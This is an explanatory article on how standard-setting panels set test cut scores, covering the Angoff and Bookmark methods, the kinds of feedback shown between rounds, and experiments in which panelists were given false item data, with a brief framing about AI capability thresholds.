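# Impact data and feedback rounds in standard-setting panels, and their use for AI thresholds

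## How panels set a cut score and what they are shown between rounds

A cut score is the score that separates passing from failing on a test, or one performance level from the next. Zieky and Perie (2006), in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, define cut scores as selected points on a test's score scale. These points are usually selected through a procedure called standard setting, in which a panel of experts judges, over several rounds, how well a person must do to pass. Between rounds, the panel members compare and discuss their judgments, and the organisers show them data, often including the share of examinees who would fail at the proposed cut score. Specialists call that share impact data, and they disagree about whether a panel should see it at all. People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a similar question when they set a capability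 threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which added safeguards or legal duties begin. The question is whether they should know which existing systems would cross the threshold before they set it.

Passing scores on the American bar examination's 200-point scale ranged from 129 to 145 across jurisdictions in 2017, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column*, so a law graduate who scored 135 passed in some places and failed in others. School tests often have several cut scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US programme that tracks what pupils know across the country, has three, which mark the lower edges of its Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels.

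Early standard setters treated the task as estimating a correct cut score, which a good procedure would find. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, recounts how measurement specialists abandoned that view. By 2004 the opposite view was standard. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, write that panels translate a policy decision into a place on the score scale rather than search for a boundary that already exists. Researchers who study feedback can therefore measure whether a piece of information moves a panel's cut score, and how far, but they have no true cut score against which to check that the panel moved in the right direction.

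### The panel and the borderline candidate

In a typical American state programme, the panel has 15 to 20 members, according to *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process* (Hambleton, 1999). Most are teachers, curriculum specialists and school administrators, and members of the public sometimes join them when the test decides who graduates from high school. NAEP reserves 30% of its panel places for the public. Licensing and certification bodies recruit panelists from the profession. In *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014), for example, all the panelists were board-certified physicians.

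A larger panel generally gives a steadier average. The usual formula for that steadiness assumes organisers draw panelists randomly and independently, but Cizek points out that real panels frequently violate this assumption. Hambleton asks for a more direct check of whether a second panel with the same kind of members would reach a similar cut score.

The panel recommends a cut score, and a body with the authority to decide, such as a state board of education, a medical board or a licensing agency, then adopts, adjusts or rejects it. In July 2019, for instance, 58 educators took part in standard setting for North Carolina's general school tests, and the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction describes their results as recommendations for state personnel to review and possibly approve. Failure rates can therefore influence both the panel's recommendation and the final decision, and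 withholding them from the panel does not stop the deciding body from considering them.

All of the panel's judgments concern the borderline candidate, an imagined examinee who is only just good enough to pass. Nedelsky, who proposed one of the first standard-setting methods in 1954, wrote of the "F-D student", who is on the line between a failing F and a passing D. Panelists imagine this person from written descriptions of what people at each performance level know and can do. Hambleton reports that the work on these descriptions takes more than two full days on NAEP.

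### Two ways to turn judgments into a number

In the Angoff method, each panelist imagines 100 borderline candidates and writes down how many would answer each test item correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates, expressed as proportions, is the score that panelist expects from a borderline candidate. The cut score is the average of these sums across the panel. William Angoff described the method in 1971 in two paragraphs and a footnote, and credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker, as Peabody notes. In Angoff's main text, panelists simply decide whether a borderline candidate would get each item right. Panels have since used the version in the footnote, in which panelists estimate probabilities.

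Cizek gives an example with 13 panelists, ten items and two rounds. In Round 1 the panelists' average ratings ranged from 57% to 82%, with a mean of 72.6%. In Round 2 they ranged from 63% to 79%, with a mean of 73.8%. The Round 2 mean is about 7.4 items out of ten, which rounds up to a pass mark of 8. The Round 1 mean would also have rounded up to 8, so on a test this short, rounding affected the pass mark more than the panelists' changes between rounds did.

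Researchers disagree about whether panelists can keep the same borderline candidate in mind throughout a test. In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education cited evidence that they could not, called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that NAEP stop using it. According to Peabody, several measurement researchers replied sharply that the literature did not support the claim. The Angoff method remains one of the most popular ways to set a cut score.

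Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996, partly to make the task easier. It spread fast. In *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, Lin (2006) counts 31 US states that had used it. The organisers print a booklet with one item to a page, ordered from easiest to hardest. A question that can earn partial credit appears several times, once for each score point. A panelist reads from the front, asks whether a borderline candidate would have at least a two-in-three chance of getting each item right, and places a marker at the first item where the answer is no.

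Counting the pages in front of the marker does not give the cut score. The conversion needs a statistical model that puts items and examinees on one scale, and the simplest is the Rasch model:

P = e^(t − b) / (1 + e^(t − b))

P is the chance of a correct answer, t is the examinee's ability and b is the item's difficulty, with t and b both measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The Bookmark method sets P at 0.67, takes b from the last item before the marker, and solves for t, which gives t = b + 0.708. That ability is the panelist's cut score, and the organisers look up the corresponding test score. Cizek and colleagues reproduce a page from a high school reading test showing item 35 in the booklet, which requires an ability of 1.725 for a 0.67 chance of a correct answer. A panelist who places the marker straight after that page sets a cut score of 1.725. The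 panel's cut score is usually the median of its members' cut scores.

The figure of 0.67 is a convention with some statistical backing. Other researchers have argued for 0.50, which makes the 0.708 term zero and the cut equal to the difficulty of the marked item. If a panelist left the marker on the same page under both criteria, the cut would be 0.7 logits higher under 0.67. In principle, a panelist using the stricter criterion should place the marker earlier in the booklet and arrive at the same ability. It is less clear whether panelists really make that adjustment, and Lin lists the possibility of moving the cut score by changing the criterion among the method's unresolved problems.

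### A three-round meeting

Before making any judgments, the panelists take the test themselves, go through the scoring rules and discuss what the performance levels mean. In the typical Bookmark meeting that Lin describes, they sit at tables of five to seven and work through the booklet together, discussing what each item measures and why it is harder than the one before. Each panelist then places a first bookmark independently.

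In Round 2, panelists stay at the same tables, and each marks in their own booklet the pages that the others at the table chose. They mainly discuss the items between the earliest and latest bookmarks, since those are the only items they disagree about. Each panelist then independently places a new bookmark. In Round 3, the organisers show the whole panel each table's median and the percentage of students who would fall into each performance level. The panelists discuss these figures as one group, and each places a final bookmark. The median of all the final bookmarks becomes the recommended cut score.

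An Angoff meeting follows the same basic steps, except that panelists write down a page of estimates instead of placing a marker. In Hambleton's general sequence, panelists rate the items, discuss their ratings alongside data on how examinees did on each item, and rate again. The organisers then compute a cut score, show the panel the passing rate it implies, and let the panel revise.

Panellists return to private judgment after each discussion to limit the group's influence on them. A 1989 review of social influence in standard setting, summarised by Cizek, concluded that discussion tends to polarise opinions, especially subjective ones, and that people move further when they learn of an extreme group average than when they see the whole spread of opinions. The review listed recording judgments privately among the remedies. Some programmes hold no meeting at all. Peabody's physicians worked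 online and alone, with no need to reach a consensus. Each first answered the item as if sitting the exam, then rated it, and consulted the data to calibrate their own sense of difficulty.

Starting in the 2017–18 school year, South Carolina law required schools to hold back third graders whose reading scores fell in the lowest achievement level, unless they qualified for a good-cause exemption. Data Recognition Corporation's *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report* describes how a panel set the upper boundary of that level. A testing contractor convened the 25 panelists, about two thirds of them classroom teachers, for two days in February 2017. They used a Bookmark booklet of 49 items and the 50% criterion. After Round 1, the median of the five tables was page 12, and individual bookmarks ranged from page 2 to page 16. The tables then discussed their placements, and the Round 2 median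 was page 10. Before Round 3, each table leader explained the table's reasoning to the room, and the whole panel saw for the first time how many students would fall on each side of the cut. The Round 3 median was page 6, and individual bookmarks ranged from page 5 to page 11. That cut would have placed 5.3% of the previous spring's test-takers in the lowest level.

Pages in a Bookmark booklet are unevenly spaced in difficulty, so those median page numbers don't show how far the cut score moved. By the item difficulties in the report's appendix, going from page 12 to page 10 lowered the cut by about 0.01 logits, and going from page 10 to page 6 lowered it by about 0.31. Nearly all of the drop came after both the impact data and the table leaders' explanations, and results from one panel without a comparison group can't separate the two effects.

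### Four kinds of feedback

Panels may see four kinds of information between rounds: other panelists' judgments, item difficulty data, impact data, and results from other tests. Programmes differ mainly in when they introduce each kind. In 2018, the state education department and the research organisation WestEd ran Maryland's panels for its new science tests. They showed impact data later than South Carolina's organisers did, and then went on to show more. *Using Data to Inform Standard-Setting Recommendations*, by Judkins and Gaertner, describes the sequence.

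| Feedback | Hambleton's general sequence | Lin's typical Bookmark meeting | South Carolina 2017 | Maryland 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other panelists' judgments | After the first ratings | After Rounds 1 and 2 | After every round | After every round |
| Item difficulty data | After the first ratings | In the booklet's order, before Round 1 | In the booklet's order, before Round 1 | After Round 2 |
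| Impact data | After the panel's cut score is known | After Round 2 | After Rounds 2 and 3 | After Round 3 |
| Results from other tests | None | None | None on the agenda | After Round 3, in a joint review |

**Other panelists' judgments** are nearly always the first feedback panelists receive. Each panelist learns where the others at the table put their marks, or sees the table's median and range. Hambleton also recommends feedback on whether each panelist's own ratings are consistent with one another. The purpose is agreement. Judkins and Gaertner say that when convergence is the goal, panelists need to know how their judgments compare with their colleagues'. This kind of feedback contains no information about examinees.

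**Item difficulty data** show how examinees performed on each item. The simplest figure is the share who answered the item correctly, which specialists call the item's p-value (unrelated to the p-value of a significance test). Some panels also see how many examinees chose each wrong option, or how success on the item rises from the weakest tenth of examinees to the strongest. One reason to show these figures is that experts often misjudge how hard an item is for a borderline examinee. Peabody's review of the research found that panelists expected too little of borderline examinees in some studies and too much in others.

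The overall share of correct answers describes all examinees, but a panelist in an Angoff meeting is supposed to be thinking about the borderline ones. Few examinees score exactly at the pass mark, so counting only their answers rarely gives a usable figure. Organisers can instead use the Rasch formula to estimate the share of examinees at the pass mark who would answer the item correctly, which is called a conditional p-value. Suppose the pass mark lies at an ability of t = 1.0 and an item has a difficulty of b = 0.4. Then P = e^0.6 / (1 + e^0.6) = 1.82 / 2.82, or 65%. For an examinee well above the pass mark, at t = 1.8, the same item gives 80%. A panelist who saw only a figure like that might expect too much of borderline examinees.

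Conditional p-values are calculated for candidates at the current pass mark, so their sum over the whole test is the score such a candidate can expect to get. A panelist who copied every value onto the rating form would therefore vote for the standard already in force. In a Bookmark meeting, the items in the booklet are ordered by examinees' actual performance, so panelists work with item data from the start of Round 1, whether or not it is called feedback.

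**Impact data** concern the cut score as a whole. The failure rate is the share of the score distribution that lies below the cut:

failure rate = (number of examinees who score below the cut) / (number of all examinees)

When there are several performance levels, the panel sees the percentage of test-takers in each. Maryland's panelists also saw these figures by demographic group. A failure rate doesn't show which item judgments to change, so a panelist who finds it too high still has to decide that. Maryland's organisers believed that panelists have a right to know the impact of their recommendations, but they showed the figures last because they also believed impact data should be "a reality check, not a starting point". Some methods skip the feedback stage and build the failure rate into the calculation. In Hofstee's method, which Cizek describes, each panelist names the lowest and highest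 cut scores and failure rates they would accept, and the cut score falls where the panel's answers meet the actual score distribution.

The term "normative data", common in older writing, covers any information on how examinees performed. It can mean item difficulty, impact data or both. According to Cizek, it usually means item difficulty in Angoff panels, so a finding about "normative data" may not be about failure rates.

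**Results from other tests** give panelists an outside comparison for the proposed cut score. After their three rounds, Maryland's grade 5 and grade 8 panels met together and compared their results with those from similar states' science tests, NAEP science, and the mathematics and English tests that Maryland pupils took. They then considered whether the cut scores would make sense to students, parents and the public, and how to adjust them if not. Other programmes use the benchmarks of the ACT and SAT college entrance tests, or the previous year's results on the test being replaced. Cizek and Mueller presented a version for Bookmark panels in the exam review published by CLEAR (2024), an association of professional regulators. Their proposed "historical bookmark" marks where earlier pass rates would fall in the booklet.

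Measurement theory gives little guidance on whether to include such comparisons. If the only goal is to say what students can do, there is no technical reason to bring in another test, according to the Center for Assessment's *Using Reference Data to Inform Standard-Setting* (2025). States do it for policy reasons. For example, they may define "proficient" as being on track for college, or know that the public will not accept a proficiency rate far below the NAEP one. According to the same guidance, comparison figures shown early may shape panelists' first thoughts, while figures shown at the end may have little effect because people find it hard to give up positions they already hold. This also applies to impact data, so the timing differences in the bottom half of the table could affect the cut scores that panels set.

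All of this assumes that panelists read the data correctly. In South Carolina, 24 of the 25 panelists rated the impact data "very useful" and the other rated it "useful", but those ratings don't show that they understood it. Critics of the Bookmark method have long complained that panelists misread what they see. Baron, Sireci and Slater (2021), in *Evaluating Panelists' Understanding of Standard Setting Data*, tested this by surveying eight panels of teachers who were setting standards on an alternate assessment, a test for students with special needs who cannot take the general one. Many panelists understood the data and others did not. Some read more into the statistics on the panel's own judgments than those statistics represent, even though a list of colleagues' bookmarks looks like the easiest of the four kinds of data to grasp. Baron and colleagues recommend better training, and checks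 on whether it worked. Their evidence comes from questionnaires in one testing programme, so it shows that misreadings happen but cannot show whether a misreading led any panelist to move a bookmark.

### Convergence and shift

Feedback can affect a panel's judgments in two different ways, which an invented example shows separately. Five panelists set a cut score on a test whose scores are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 10. They propose cut scores in Round 1, discuss them, and propose again in Round 2. They then see the failure rate and propose a third time.

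| Round | Five proposals | Mean | Range | Failure rate at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before any feedback | 64, 68, 70, 72, 76 | 70 | 12 points | 42% |
| 2, after discussion | 67, 69, 70, 71, 73 | 70 | 6 points | 42% |
| 3, after seeing the failure rate | 63, 65, 65, 65, 67 | 65 | 4 points | 24% |

The failure rates follow from treating scores as normally distributed. A cut of 70 is 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, so 42% of scores fall below it. A cut of 65 is 0.7 standard deviations below the mean, and 24% of scores fall below it.

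Discussion here produced convergence, halving the spread of the panelists' marks. The initial disagreement was serious, since the most lenient panelist's mark would have failed 21% of examinees and the strictest one's 66%. But it was symmetrical, so discussion left the average, and every examinee's result, the same. Seeing the failure rate produced a shift, lowering the average by five points, so that about 180 in every 1,000 examinees now pass instead of failing. Either effect can occur without the other. If all five panelists had taken five points off their Round 1 marks, the cut would have shifted just as far with no convergence. South Carolina's panel showed both effects, as its bookmarks drew closer together in each round while the median fell.

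The distinction matters for reading technical reports, which tend to present agreement among panelists as a sign of quality. In the example, the standard error of the panel's mean, by the usual formula, falls from 2.0 points in Round 1 to 1.0 in Round 2 and 0.6 in Round 3, even though the cut moved most in that last round. Because the panelists have talked to each other and seen the same figures, their later judgments are no longer independent, so the small standard error overstates how close a new panel would come to the same cut score.

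A failure rate also depends on which examinees took the test. If a better-prepared group with a mean of 77 took the same test, the original cut of 70 would fail 24% of them, the same rate that the five panelists reached by lowering the cut to 65. A panel alarmed by a 42% failure rate therefore can't tell from that figure alone whether it set the standard too high or the examinees came from a weak year.

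## What discussion and item data each change

Panels usually discuss their estimates and see item difficulty data in the same break between rounds, so comparing ratings before and after the break measures both effects together. To separate them, researchers have to hold back the data until the panelists have talked and rated again. They also need something to check the ratings against. Since there is no true cut score, they can treat each Angoff estimate as a prediction about examinees and compare it with how examinees close to an existing pass mark did.

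Most of these studies report two correlations. One is between different panelists' ratings, and is high when panelists agree on which items are harder. The other is between the ratings and the items' conditional p-values at the existing pass mark. Neither correlation depends on the overall level of the ratings. A panelist who overrated borderline candidates by ten percentage points on every item would have a perfect correlation with the conditional p-values, but would set a cut score ten percentage points above the existing pass mark.

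### Ratings before and after the data arrive

Clauser, Swanson and Harik (2002) compared the first and last ratings of three groups of panelists. According to Peabody's summary, discussion drew the panelists in each group towards a common rating, but until they saw item difficulty data, their ratings correlated with the conditional p-values no better than before training. Clauser, Harik and colleagues (2009) also found that discussion raised the correlations among panelists but did not change the correlations with actual item difficulty. The panelists' ratings followed item difficulty much more closely after they saw each item's success rate for examinees at several score levels, including the top tenth, the bottom tenth and those close to the cut score. Peabody takes this to suggest that discussion without data is of little use.

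Busch and Jaeger reported a similar pattern in 1990 for the National Teacher Examinations. The later experiments that Peabody reviews all come from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, so the best evidence on this point covers a narrow range of tests and panelists.

It is less clear how poor the ratings are before panelists see the data. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a paper on a British postgraduate exam for physicians, cites recent studies as suggesting that such ratings are "close to being random". Katz (2019), in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, cites a more favorable 2003 research review, in which Hambleton, Sireci and colleagues concluded that teachers and item writers are fairly good at ranking items by difficulty, even when they can't say exactly how hard each one is.

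Panelists' ratings depend on which item data they see, as well as on whether they see any. Clauser, Mee and Margolis (2013; also summarised by Peabody) randomly split panelists into two groups. One group saw how many examinees chose each wrong option. The other also saw each item's success rate for every tenth of the examinees, from weakest to strongest. Panelists could roughly estimate an item's overall success rate from the wrong-option counts, so the second group's extra information was mainly the breakdown by ability. The second group changed its initial ratings more than the first did, and its final ratings tracked the conditional p-values (success rates at a given level of ability) more closely.

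*Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) describes a disagreement in which some authors consider the need for data a fatal flaw in the Angoff method, while others think it appropriate for experts to combine data with their own judgment. The critics have a point when the data are conditional p-values, since copying those only reproduces the existing pass mark. Combining data with judgment is easiest to defend if panelists use the data to correct their sense of which items are hard, but still decide for themselves how much a borderline candidate should be able to do.

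### One panel, two tests

OCR, a British exam board, normally sets pass marks for its multiple-choice vocational tests in two Angoff rounds. Panelists make their first estimates at home, then revise them at a meeting where they discuss the items and see what share of all candidates answered each one correctly. In an experiment reported in 2008, a panel followed this routine for one test but discussed another without the data. The panelists were seven specialists in teaching exercise and fitness, five of whom had used the Angoff method before. They first met to discuss the 27 items of Test 1 without the data, and an hour later they discussed the 28 items of Test 2 with it. At both meetings they could revise each estimate after the group had discussed the item.

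Both tests used anatomy and physiology items from a bank with known Rasch difficulties, which gave a statistical pass mark of 18 for each test. Just over 100 students sat each one. Candidates were borderline if their scores fell within one standard error of measurement of the pass mark, a margin that allows for the imprecision in a single score. There were 38 on Test 1 and 46 on Test 2, and their answers provided a direct check on the panel's estimates.

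| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and item data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates changed, average per panelist | 5.14 of 27 | 11.29 of 28 |
| Fewest and most changes by one panelist | 0 and 10 | 1 and 22 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results, before and after the meeting | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.60, then 0.79 |
| Panel's pass mark, before and after | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |
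| Statistical pass mark | 18 | 18 |

When the panelists had data, they changed about twice as many estimates, and their ordering of the items moved closer to the borderline candidates' results. The average absolute gap between an estimate and the actual result shrank by 2.6 percentage points on Test 2 and hardly changed on Test 1.

The pass marks moved much less than the individual estimates. On Test 2 the ratings fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points per item, which was not statistically significant. Over 28 items that comes to about 0.4 of a mark, which became a full mark after rounding. The data improved the panel's ordering of the items, but the panel still expected more of borderline candidates than they had achieved. On Test 1 the pass mark stayed at 21 after discussion. This is weak evidence that discussion never changes a cut score, since Hurtz and Auerbach's 2003 meta-analysis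 found that it tends to raise it. Some panelists were significantly stricter than others before they saw the data, and they remained so afterwards.

The study had one small panel that held its two meetings in a fixed order, so what the panelists learned in the first discussion may have helped them in the second. A second panel was supposed to take the tests in reverse order, but recruitment fell short. The tests also differed. Students did better on Test 1, probably because taking Test 2 first had given them practice, and four of the seven panelists thought Test 2 harder than usual. The starting correlations of 0.23 and 0.60 show that the panelists understood the second test's items far better before either meeting. The same seven people were close to random on one test and moderately good on the other, which fits both sides of the disagreement over unaided ratings.

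A further problem, which also affects the medical experiments, is that the feedback overlaps with the data used to check the estimates. The item data for Test 2 covered all 117 students who sat it, including the 46 borderline candidates whose answers later served as the check. A panelist who moved every estimate towards the printed figure would have raised the correlation without learning anything about the items. Conditional p-values and the feedback panelists receive also both come from examinees' past answers. A higher correlation after feedback therefore shows that panelists used the data, but not that they weighed it sensibly. When researchers supplied deliberately wrong figures, panelists used those as well.

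Peabody's physicians rated items alone, so they saw data without discussion, a condition that neither of OCR's meetings tested. Whether they relied on the data depended mostly on whether they had answered the item correctly themselves. Physicians who had answered correctly tended to keep their own sense of the item's difficulty, even when the data contradicted it. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that data mainly sway people who already have a reason to doubt their own judgment. Panelists who know the subject very well may therefore benefit least from the data, even on items that borderline candidates find surprisingly hard.

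### Agreement and error

Averaging a panel's ratings removes errors that point in different directions but not errors that the panelists share, and there is evidence that they share many. In the 2013 studies by Clauser, Mee and Margolis, the two groups' first ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the conditional p-values. The panelists evidently had a common view of what makes an item hard that only partly matched examinees' results. If everyone in a profession regards a topic as basic, for example, the whole panel may overestimate how many newcomers know it, and discussion would probably make the panelists more confident in that estimate.

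In an invented example of how discussion can affect such an error, five panelists estimate how many of 100 borderline candidates would answer an item correctly. The actual figure is 55. In the first version, each panelist moves halfway towards the group's average after discussion. In the other two, each moves halfway towards the estimate of a forceful colleague, which is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

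| | Five estimates | Range | Mean | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 55, 65, 70, 75, 85 | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| All move towards the average | 62.5, 67.5, 70, 72.5, 77.5 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| All move towards the highest | 70, 75, 77.5, 80, 85 | 15 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| All move towards the lowest | 55, 60, 62.5, 65, 70 | 15 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

All three discussions halve the range, so an observer who measured only agreement would rate them equally successful. The error of the mean stays the same in one, grows by half in another and halves in the last. A standard identity explains why growing agreement can feel like progress to the people in the room:

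average squared error of the panelists = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

Before discussion, the panelists' average squared error is 325, made up of 225 from the squared error of their mean and 100 from the variance among them. After everyone moves towards the mean, the variance falls to 25 and the average squared error falls to 250. The typical panelist is now closer to the right answer, but the cut score depends on the mean, whose error has not changed.

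Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, tested the same idea on a larger scale by simulation, so they could measure each panel's distance from an assumed true cut score. They generated 4,900 panels whose members varied in accuracy, strictness and influence over colleagues. Ratings changed in the second round only because influential members counted for more. The average distance from the true cut score was 0.060 in Round 1 and 0.061 in Round 2, in standardised units, so the second round brought no improvement, even though the simulation gave experts extra influence. Agreement among a panel's members explained only about 5% of the variation in precision. However, the simulated panelists could sway each other but couldn't give reasons, whereas a real panelist might point out a misleading phrase that the others had missed.

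Fitzpatrick's 1989 review gives reason to expect more harmful changes too. It warned that discussion polarises opinion, so a panel that leans towards strictness beforehand may end up stricter than its original average. *Angoff anchor statements* raises the possibility that having to justify an outlying estimate also influences panelists. At OCR's meetings, the chair tried to limit the influence of vocal members by asking panelists to say only whether they had rated an item high or low, without revealing their exact estimates.

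Groups that discuss separately can each reach agreement but set different standards. In the 2002 study by Clauser, Swanson and Harik, ratings differed substantially between groups. Peabody suggests that the differences may have begun in training, when each group discussed what a minimally acceptable candidate was like. Researchers in the Netherlands analysed 15 small-group discussions from Bookmark meetings on reading and mathematics. Discussion reduced the spread of panelists' cut scores, but the scores moved in different directions in different groups. Panelists did not agree more after longer discussions, or after discussions with more arguments about what pupils learn, so growing agreement did not show that a group had examined the content closely.

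Other comparisons of separate panels are more reassuring. Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015) examined nine American licensing tests for educators, each rated by two independent panels of 14 to 23 people. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* reports that the panels differed very little, either on individual items or in their final cut scores, and that discussion didn't affect this consistency. In the dental research itself, different groups of panelists gave similar ratings to short written-answer questions but not to multiple-choice ones, perhaps because it is hard to predict how a borderline candidate will choose between plausible options. Agreement on a cut score is better evidence when it comes from two separate panels than from one, because the two panels couldn't have influenced each other. However, panels recruited from the same profession may share the same misconceptions.

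### Anonymous feedback and the Delphi method

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the mid-20th century as a structured way to draw on experts' opinions. *BARD* (2020), a paper on a group technique for building probability models, lists the Delphi method's defining features as anonymity, repeated rounds with feedback, and a final combination of the answers. Participants never meet, and each gives a judgment privately, sees the others' answers without learning who gave them, and then revises privately. This reduces the influence of powerful or dogmatic members.

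Standard-setting panels already have most of these features, but not anonymity. In a Bookmark meeting, any panellist can find out who placed the outlying bookmark. An organiser could circulate the chosen page numbers without names and keep the rest of the procedure.

It is hard to say whether that would improve the ratings. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) reports that the Delphi method leads to better decisions than uncontrolled group discussion in many fields. Its advantage could be smaller in standard-setting meetings, because a facilitator runs the discussion and private ratings follow. Fitzpatrick's review found that an extreme group average exerts a strong pull, so a Delphi summary that gives only the average could bring back some of the pressure that anonymity removes.

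Experiments outside standard setting have directly tested whether people do better when they know what others think. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had participants make estimates under three conditions, two of which gave them information about other people's answers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reports that groups were collectively less accurate in those two conditions. In that paper's mathematical model, however, seeing only the group average doesn't directly affect collective error, much as moving towards the average left the error at 15 in the invented example.

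*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports an experiment with a large live audience in Argentina. People first answered eight questions on their own, with 20 seconds for each, and later talked in small groups. Discussion made the crowd's combined answers more accurate, and the average from a few groups was more accurate than that of a much larger crowd.

These two experiments are compatible if exchanging reasons is what helps, since people who see only numbers can copy an answer but can't learn why their own was wrong. The groups in Argentina were also independent, so a mistake that spread through one group could still be offset by the others. The tables of a Bookmark panel are similarly independent until the whole room talks before the final round, which may be a reason for organisers to report the Round 2 result next to the final one. The comparison with standard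 setting holds only for predictions about items, though, because there is no factual answer against which to score a panel's view of how much a borderline candidate ought to know.

### What panelists say influenced them

Skorupski and Hambleton (2005), whose study Katz describes, gave panelists questionnaires at set points during a meeting. They asked how much the written performance descriptions, other panelists' judgments and item difficulty data had influenced the ratings. After the second round, they also asked panelists what strategy they had used. This let the researchers record how panelists' understanding of the task and confidence in their ratings changed during the meeting, which a survey at the end can't do.

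Katz doubts that such accounts can explain how panelists arrive at a rating, because people can report only the mental steps they are aware of. A panelist may sincerely say that the item data mattered most without noticing the influence of a confident colleague. Rising confidence is also a poor guide, since Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), whom Katz cites, reported that extra information can make people's predictions less accurate while making them more confident. Counts of changed estimates, like those from OCR's panel, avoid the problems of self-report, but they don't show why panelists made the changes.

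Panelists' comments are more useful for finding misunderstandings. McGinty (2005) took notes during panel discussions and found that many panelists were confused about which parts of their task concerned policy. Some panelists drift from judging whether a borderline candidate would answer an item correctly into arguing about whether the candidate should. These arguments can bring a panel closer to agreement without improving its predictions. OCR's chair explicitly told panelists to estimate what candidates would do.

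Ferdous and Plake (2005) grouped panelists by whether they had set low, middling or high cut scores and compared what they said in focus groups. All reported paying attention to the performance descriptions. Those who had set the lowest cut scores said they had also considered the testing requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law that then held American schools accountable for their pupils' results, while those who had set higher ones said they had not. Some panelists were therefore thinking about more than the items and the borderline candidate. Withholding failure rates from a panel would not stop its members from guessing how a high cut score would affect schools.

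## Experiments that gave panelists false data

Panelists can't reliably say how much item data influenced them, and researchers can't tell just from how ratings change after panelists see accurate data. Suppose a panelist expects 70 of 100 borderline candidates to answer an item correctly, then sees a figure of 50 and lowers the estimate to 58. The panelist could have reached 58 by rereading the item and noticing a wrong option that would tempt a weak candidate, or by simply moving towards the number.

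False data can separate them. Suppose the organisers show 90 instead of 50. A panelist who checks figures against the item will find nothing in it to justify 90 and should stay close to 70, while one who just moves towards the number will go up to about 82. A simple formula describes the adjustment:

revised estimate = first estimate + w × (figure shown − first estimate)

The weight w that a panelist gives the figure is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they copy it. The panelist who moves towards any number gives the figure a weight of 0.6, whether it is 50 or 90. Panelists who test the data against their own knowledge should give accurate figures more weight than false ones.

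Equal weights would show that the panelists' expertise provides little protection against bad data. That matters because the usual defence of showing item data is that experts will combine it with their own judgment. Equal weights wouldn't prove that panelists are careless, since people usually have good reason to trust statistics from an exam's own organisers.

### Shifted and swapped figures

In 2009 Clauser and colleagues reported two experiments of this kind on a medical licensing exam. In each, panelists saw accurate data for some items and false data for others, so the researchers could compare their responses to the two.

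Peabody reports that in the first experiment the researchers randomly raised or lowered the conditional p-values of about half the items by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. An item's conditional p-value is the success rate expected of candidates at the current pass mark. The researchers then altered the data shown to panelists to match, including the success rate of each tenth of the examinees and how often examinees chose each wrong option. The changes in the conditional p-values were fairly small, so even an attentive panelist could have missed them.

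In the second experiment, half of the items carried the full performance profile of a different item, which can produce much larger errors. If item difficulties follow a normal distribution and the researchers paired items at random, over a quarter of the pairs would differ in difficulty by more than 1.5 standard deviations. A swapped profile should also look realistic, because real examinees produced it, so a panelist would have to think about the item's content to notice the mistake.

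In both experiments, panelists substantially changed their ratings whether or not the data was accurate. The researchers concluded that panelists relied on the data when it disagreed with their expectations. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* reports that the panelists' first ratings had correlated only weakly with the items' actual difficulty, which helps to explain this reliance. Panelists with only a vague idea of which items are hard have the most need for the data, but they also seem the least able to notice errors in it.

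*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* quotes a warning that panelists may be "essentially replacing their content-based judgments with norm-referenced judgements", which means judging an item by how examinees performed instead of by what it demands of them. If a panelist changes a judgment to follow a figure that belongs to another item, the content of the item being judged can't be the reason for the change.

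The amount of data may also have affected how closely the 2009 panelists followed the false figures. Clauser, Mee and Margolis compared two data formats in 2013 and found that panelists followed the fuller one more closely. The 2009 panelists saw the fuller format, so they might have followed the false figures less if they had seen only how many examinees chose each option.

### Warning the panel

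The 2009 panelists had no particular reason to suspect the figures. In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) told three panels about the earlier experiments and said that some of their data were false, but not which. They also instructed the panelists to use a figure only if they believed it. According to Peabody, the items and the false data were the same as in 2009.

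The warned panelists used the data less than panelists in the earlier studies had, but the size of their changes still depended little on whether a figure was accurate. In the example of the panelist who starts at 70, a warning like this might cut w from 0.6 to 0.3 for all figures. The false figure of 90 would then do less harm, raising the estimate to 76 instead of 82, but the accurate figure of 50 would also do less good, lowering it to 64 instead of 58.

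Peabody calls the reduced use of the data "hardly surprising". This is the weaker of the two findings, because it compares panels from separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. The comparison between accurate and false figures is stronger because Mee and colleagues randomly chose which items received false data, and the same panelists rated both kinds. Telling panelists to be sceptical apparently doesn't help them identify which data to distrust.

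### Forty-six physicians and inverted figures

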